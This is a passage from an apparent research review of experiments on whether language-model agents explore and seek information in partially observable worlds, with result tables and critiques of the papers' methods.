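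Some of those deaths may have followed good decisions, since an ideal agent would also take large risks under this scoring. But poor inference caused at least some of the failures. In one variation, o1-mini wrote down its guess about where the hazards were after each percept and was shown that guess before its next move. Its success rate rose from 65.3% to 78.7%. The model could have worked out everything in the guess from the list of percepts, so the improvement probably came from better reasoning about them. In another variation, GPT-4o-mini checked each move before making it. Its success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.7%, which could be due to chance.

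We can't tell from the experiment why the models explored. Li and colleagues used none of the four controls, and they would have to change the game to use them. The agent moves by naming any unvisited square next to one it has visited, so going back through the start takes no more moves than going forward. Any unvisited square may also contain the gold, so a safe move made for information is also part of the search for gold. The list of percepts also comes with advice to prioritize exploring squares that the model has confirmed as safe, so a model that explores might just be following that advice.

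### Poor inference or neglected information

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* comes closer to testing inference alone. A hand-written program tracks where each object could be, and the language model can query it at any time. The small models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B did better with the program than with a plain record of their past observations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved most of the tasks in two of the three test worlds without the program. In the third, a grid where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, it did substantially better when it could query the program.

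The program also supplied some knowledge that the models couldn't have inferred. In one household task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the program, it used up its moves searching places such as shelves and drawers, including some where the game never puts eggs. The program's list left out the places where the game never puts eggs. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of better inference and better starting assumptions together.

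Other models could use information but didn't seek it. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) gave models a simulated robot arm that missed every commanded position by the same unknown distance. A few test movements would reveal the error. The best of four existing planning methods, using Gemini Flash 2.0, succeeded in 6% of tasks. When Fang and Ke prompted the same model to test its assumptions before planning, it succeeded in 80%. The prompt didn't tell it what was wrong with the arm, so the model must have been able to work that out from the tests. Their method also had the model summarise what it had learned, which may account for some of the improvement.

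The benefit varied with the model and the task. GPT-4o's success rate with the faulty arm rose only from 12% to 22%. One task was to rearrange several stacks of blocks when the contents of one storage space were unknown at the start. On that task, GPT-4o succeeded in 26% of cases with Fang and Ke's method and 50% with the best alternative.

The prompt includes an instruction to gather information, so we can't treat the model's tests as evidence of a motive. Even if the arm's position readings were random, the model might still make test movements because of the instruction. An experimenter would have to remove the instruction before applying the controls.

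### Learning more than the task requires

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested what models had learned about a place while doing tasks there. They built 30 text-adventure worlds with three to 20 rooms, and 224 tasks chosen to take the agent past as many rooms and objects as possible. After the tasks, the agent answered questions about the world, 1,967 in all. Some were about where an object was or how two rooms were connected. Others were about properties the agent could discover only by trying something, such as whether a box was locked.

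| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score | Score on hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 43.7% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz. Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks is a poor guide to how well a model understands its surroundings. They also argue that the main obstacle to understanding is a weak incentive to explore, because models usually learn to finish a task in as few moves as possible.

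The quiz's scoring makes that second conclusion doubtful. If an agent never had the chance to observe a fact, the correct response is that the question can't be answered. An agent that stayed in the first room could therefore score close to 100% by saying it didn't know the rest. The low scores on hidden properties might mean that the models claimed to know things they had never checked, or forgot what they had found. A better measure of exploration would be the share of questions for which the agent had seen the evidence.

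Even if the models did explore too little for the quiz, that needn't be a mistake, because an agent that expects no quiz has no reason to open a box its task doesn't require. Liu and colleagues could test this directly with the announcement control. They would tell the agent about the quiz in half the worlds, tell it in the other half that nothing would follow the tasks, and compare how many unnecessary boxes it opened.

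In *MISR*, described in the first section, an agent explores freely before it receives its questions. Ye, Shi and colleagues used a similar arrangement with more models in *Look Before You Leap* (2026). They put each model in three text worlds, about household chores, science experiments and crafting, and asked it to gather as much useful information as possible within 100 steps. They counted how many predefined checkpoints, such as locations and important objects, the model found. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B then attempted tasks in the same worlds using the explorer's notes.

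| Explorer | Checkpoints found | Change in Qwen3-4B's later success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | -0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | -1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | -2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | -0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | -1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The most relevant result for our question is that the two small models became worse at acquiring knowledge after training that rewarded them only for completing tasks. Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring after about nine steps on average, compared with about 50 before training. It may have learned that stopping early was usually fine in its training tasks. If knowledge is useful for many tasks, we might expect such training to make models better at acquiring it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that task training always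 produces a general habit of seeking information, but it comes from two small models, trained and tested in the same kinds of worlds.

Poor notes seem to have made Qwen3-4B slightly worse at its tasks, although most of the losses are small enough to be due to chance. Good's theorem rules out such a loss from free information for an ideal agent, which would ignore unhelpful notes. Qwen3-4B is not an ideal agent, so the notes could well have distracted it.

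Ye and colleagues then trained the models with one exploration run for every five task runs, rewarding them for the checkpoints they found while exploring. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 77.2% of tasks after this training, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. When both versions could explore before the task, the first version's success rate rose to 79.5% and the second's fell to 73.5%. In the failed runs the researchers analysed, training for exploration raised the share of information-seeking actions from 1.0% to 7.5%.

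The reward for checkpoints works like an information bonus. It made the model better at tasks it hadn't yet received, but because of it, the model would probably keep exploring even if we gave it a goal that needed no information.

### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closest to the goal-swap control, though they used an object rather than information. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

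Most of the key-fetching stopped when the key became useless, so most of it was a means of reaching the goal. The rest looks like habit, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In a third version, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, but it didn't have to go out of its way to do so. To tell whether the key affected its choice, we would need to know how often it took the same route without the key.

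A fully visible grid contains no hidden facts, so none of this is information seeking. But a similar habit could affect an experiment in the cave if a language model had memorised the textbook solution. Besides using fresh caves, an experimenter could rename the pits, the wumpus and the percepts, and explain the rules using the new names.

Arghal and colleagues also tried a grid where fog covered every square until the agent came within three squares of it. GPT-OSS-20B needlessly retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, made the same errors except for walking into walls. Both models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the current position and hardly mentioned earlier moves. The researchers give no error counts, and they set the foggy grid aside because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability to reach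 the goal or weren't pursuing it.

Their work on the visible grid offers a way to make that separation. They trained a small program to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the errors came from a faulty picture of the grid, though mistakes in the reconstruction could also make some wrong moves look sensible. In the cave, a similar method might show whether a model that skips a reading represents the pit's location as already known when it isn't.

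### Newer models and unfamiliar rules

Later models can learn a great deal from experiments they choose themselves. In *ExplorationBench*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent systems a made-up programming language and a manual that was wrong about many of its rules. For example, one command counted positions in a list from one, although the manual gave zero. Each system had four rounds to write test programs and see the results. It then had to solve 70 new problems without running any programs.

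Claude Opus 5 solved 3.8% of the problems before exploring and 89.0% after its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11.0% to 88.1%. When the systems had the same number of turns but saw no results, none scored above 11.0%. Like the comparison with a deaf agent in the arrow example, this shows that the improvement came almost entirely from seeing the results of experiments. These systems did not play LLM-Cave, but their scores suggest that older models' failures there are a poor guide to what current models can do.

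Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who chose the experiments. The median score was 67.4% when systems chose their own and 41.2% when each system received the experiments from its own best run. They conclude that exploration works best when a system designs its own experiments. However, much of the difference may come from selecting the best run, because the 67.4% uses the best of three runs for each system and the 41.2% uses a single run. If we use each system's average over its three runs, the median for self-chosen experiments is 43.0%. The content of the experiments clearly mattered, since the median was only 5.7% when every system received the same fixed set.

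Even when a system had correctly stated every rule a problem required, it solved the problem only 73.4% of the time. Results also varied greatly between runs. Kimi K3 finished one run at 5.7% and another at 79.0%, so an experimenter could learn very little about a system's ability from a single run.

In a second made-up world, which used altered rules of logic, the systems scored 96% to 100% when Zhang and colleagues told them the rules. The best score after exploration was 81.0%, so the systems had more trouble discovering these rules than using them.

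These results don't show why the systems sought information. The researchers asked them to explore, and in the programming world the systems used at least 45 of the 48 available tests in every run. The tests carried no penalty, so we can't tell how much a system would have given up for one. Zhang and colleagues could find out by subtracting points for each test. They could also tell a system in some runs that it would have no problems to solve afterward, and see whether it kept testing.
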